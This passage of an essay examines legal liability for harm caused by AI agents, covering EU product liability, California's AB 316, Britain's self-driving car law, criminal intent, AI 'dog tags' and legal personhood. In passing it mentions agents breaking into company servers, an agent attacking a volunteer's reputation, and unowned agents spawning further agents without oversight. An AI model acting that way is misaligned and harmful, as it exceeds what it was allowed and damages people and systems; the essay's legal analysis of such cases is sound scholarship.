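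Weil prefers strict liability and compares developers to people who keep wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does if it escapes, however strong the cage was. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, and the developer has a reason to take precautions that no court has yet thought of.

### Product liability in Europe

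The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict liability to software by expressly treating it as a product. This includes AI systems but not free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer must compensate an injured person if the product was defective and the defect caused the damage. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it is due to apply to products put on the market or into service after that date.

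A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale and the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside it. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that later arise from software updates under their control. Matthias's lift company could therefore not escape liability merely by showing that its software had changed its own settings.

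The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely.

A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence is a strict version of the knowledge condition, because it depends on what anyone could have known, rather than what the company knew.

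In the ambulance case, the patient's family could argue that the traffic controller was defective because it had no way to give ambulances priority. The vendor could not reduce its liability by citing the manager's staffing cuts. But if a court decided that the city's monthly retraining had substantially modified the controller, the city would count as the manufacturer.

The directive does little for the victims of the four incidents. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a company whose servers an agent has broken into or a volunteer whose reputation has suffered. An experimental model used only in its developer's own laboratory might also fall outside the directive, since the developer has not put it on the market.

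In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims.

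### Rules on who may blame the machine

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law only partly closes the responsibility gap, because it creates no new duty and a defendant can still bring evidence that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with others. A company that took every reasonable precaution can therefore still win, but it has to show what it did.

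Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, points out a weakness in these frameworks when agents from several companies work together. Suppose company X's agent passes a task to company Y's agent, which calls on one from company Z, and the combination causes harm. None of the three companies is allowed to argue that the AI acted alone, but each can blame the other two. No person chose the combination, and the customer may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan wants legislators to require records of how such agents interact, much as Hu and colleagues propose.

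Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach by specifying in advance who must answer for a self-driving car. A company has to take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself, and a regulator can fine the company, demand changes or withdraw the authorisation. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the driving, such as speeding. This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't do so within the time allowed. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or provides false safety information, and the penalties are heavier if this leads to a death or serious injury.

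Most of this scheme is not yet in force, and the government has been aiming for the second half of 2027. A 2018 Act already has the insurer compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The British scheme comes closest to closing a responsibility gap before any harm occurs, because the company already knows it will have to answer for it. The scheme also makes a moral crumple zone less likely, though much depends on how much time people get to take over from the car. It works because cars need permission to use the road and carry number plates, neither of which is required for an agent that someone rents for a few dollars a month.

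### Crimes without a criminal

Criminal law leaves the clearest gap. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and in the two OpenAI cases no person is known to have had one. The main American statute on computer crime covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Members of the Washington panel warned against presuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. Under some statutes, however, recklessness is enough for a conviction, without proof of intent.

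Two legal scholars, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, think that courts can get round the problem because they have never been able to look inside a defendant's mind. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute it to a person or company, after weighing five factors:

- how far the system went beyond what a human had directed;
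- whether it kept pursuing its aim in spite of obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- how hard it is to explain or reconstruct what it did;
- where it was in use, and how vulnerable the people there were.

Treating software's persistence as intention may work well for compensation, since the law already attributes intentions to companies, which have no minds. It is much harder to defend for crimes, because a conviction is a public statement that someone deserves condemnation. If a court punished a manager on this basis, he could fairly object that he had no such intention, as Danaher did on behalf of General Yamashita.

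*Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Edison) describes two more modest options that Australia is considering: an offence of failing to prevent harm by one's AI system, and criminal penalties for very serious breaches of safety standards. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The first option resembles an offence for foreign bribery that Australia has had since 2024, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe and the company had no adequate procedures to stop this. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the directors wanted the bribe.

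An offence of this kind punishes people or companies for their own failure to take precautions, so it does not depend on finding an intention in the machine. It also resembles Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's duty to close control gaps. But Edison notes that the government has not yet defined how much a company must have known or how careless it must have been. Until it does, companies cannot know what the law requires of them. In the United States, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced a bill in October 2026 that would make both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable when an agent hacks someone, according to Dickinson Wright.

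*The AI Criminal Mastermind* was therefore right that an agent can do what would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being guilty of that crime. Somebody may still have been reckless or negligent, and legislators can make that a crime in its own right.

### Developers and their customers

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks that important gaps in liability remain, above all for the companies that develop AI models. American courts have long been reluctant to treat software as a product, and developers sell it under contracts that disclaim responsibility. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts threw out such disclaimers for physical goods in the last century but have mostly let them stand for software. Even if American courts did treat AI as a product, "strict" liability for a faulty design would usually involve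 weighing the design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to a negligence test.

Some developers are passing more of the risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes a major provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Such a clause determines which of the two companies ultimately pays. It generally can't take away the rights of people who never signed it, so a victim could still sue the developer if the law provides a claim.

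In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT, claiming both negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A ruling for the state would narrow the gap that Rossini describes. The gap could remain for models that anyone may download and modify, because developers lose control of these models once they publish them. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk* argues that more of the responsibility should then fall on whoever puts the model to use.

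### Dogs, foxes and wolves

The hardest case for any of these laws is an agent with no identifiable owner. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have suggested a scheme based on medieval English law about animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains how they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

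| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice. The city has to correct it and compensate anyone harmed. | Fox: a free language model that thousands of people have copied and altered. Society mostly tolerates it. |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients. The hospital is liable, under closer regulation. | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents without human oversight. Regulators keep them away from anything dangerous. |

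Weinstock proposes that agents carry digital "dog tags" recording their owner, abilities and permissions. If a wolf still does harm, compensation could come from an industry-funded insurance pool or a government fund.

The scheme's main merit is that it treats ownership as something regulators can influence. Websites could refuse to deal with untagged agents. Such a rule might have helped Shambaugh, since the agent that attacked him depended on ordinary websites to submit its code and publish its post.

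But tags work best when owners mean to behave well. An owner who wants anonymity can remove a tag or copy someone else's, so websites would need a reliable way to check them. It was also much easier for medieval villagers to tell a dog from a wolf than it would be to make the same distinction between agents. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, although the agents belonged to a wealthy company that identified itself within days. Weil would describe the same agents as wild animals that someone had chosen to keep, which fits the facts better. The description a court accepts matters a good deal because the company pays under Weil's rule, whereas a common fund may pay for harm done by a wolf. Developers should not be able to avoid paying for the harm an agent does by losing control of it.

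### Making the AI a legal person

Weinstock also suggests that the law could treat an untraceable agent somewhat like a corporation, which can own property, be sued and be fined. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not take up the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

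Legal personhood need not imply that a machine has a mind or deserves blame. A port can seize a ship to pay for damage even if the owner is overseas, though the ship cannot feel guilt. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* defends personhood on roughly these practical grounds.

The strongest practical objection to making agents legal persons is that an agent, unlike a ship, may have no assets, which would make a judgment against it worthless. A developer could even set up thousands of agents as separate legal persons with empty accounts and let them take the blame. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Legislators could require each agent to hold insurance or a deposit, but somebody has to pay for those. If regulators can identify the payer, they could make that person liable directly.

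Legal personhood therefore adds something only for agents that hold assets and have no traceable owner. Seizing those assets would compensate victims, and disabling the agents would protect other people. Sparrow's objection about punishment still applies to any further sanction.

### Whether compensation settles the moral question

With enough strict liability and insurance, a society could ensure that someone always pays. Danaher expected this but thought people would still want retribution. Other evidence suggests that many victims also want an explanation. In a 1994 survey in *The Lancet*, Charles Vincent and colleagues asked 227 patients and relatives why they were taking legal action over medical injuries. Besides money, they wanted honesty, recognition of what they had been through, and assurance that the same thing would not happen to others. People who sue may be angrier than other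 victims, so the survey cannot show what victims in general want.

New Zealand has separated compensation from blame since 1974. A public fund pays people injured in accidents, regardless of who was at fault, and they mostly cannot sue for damages. The country still prosecutes people for serious carelessness, and since the 1990s patients have been able to complain to a commissioner, who can investigate and report. Compensation also seems not to have settled the question of blame in Australia's Robodebt case, where the welfare body ACOSS called the outcome devastating even though the victims had already received large sums.

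Strict liability can make it less likely that anyone explains what went wrong. A claimant who does not have to prove fault has less reason to investigate it, and a company can settle early without admitting anything, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's family. If the vendor of the traffic controller pays because its product was defective, the patient's family will get their money from a company that did not know about the staffing cuts, and the manager who dismissed the last operator may never have to explain that decision to them.
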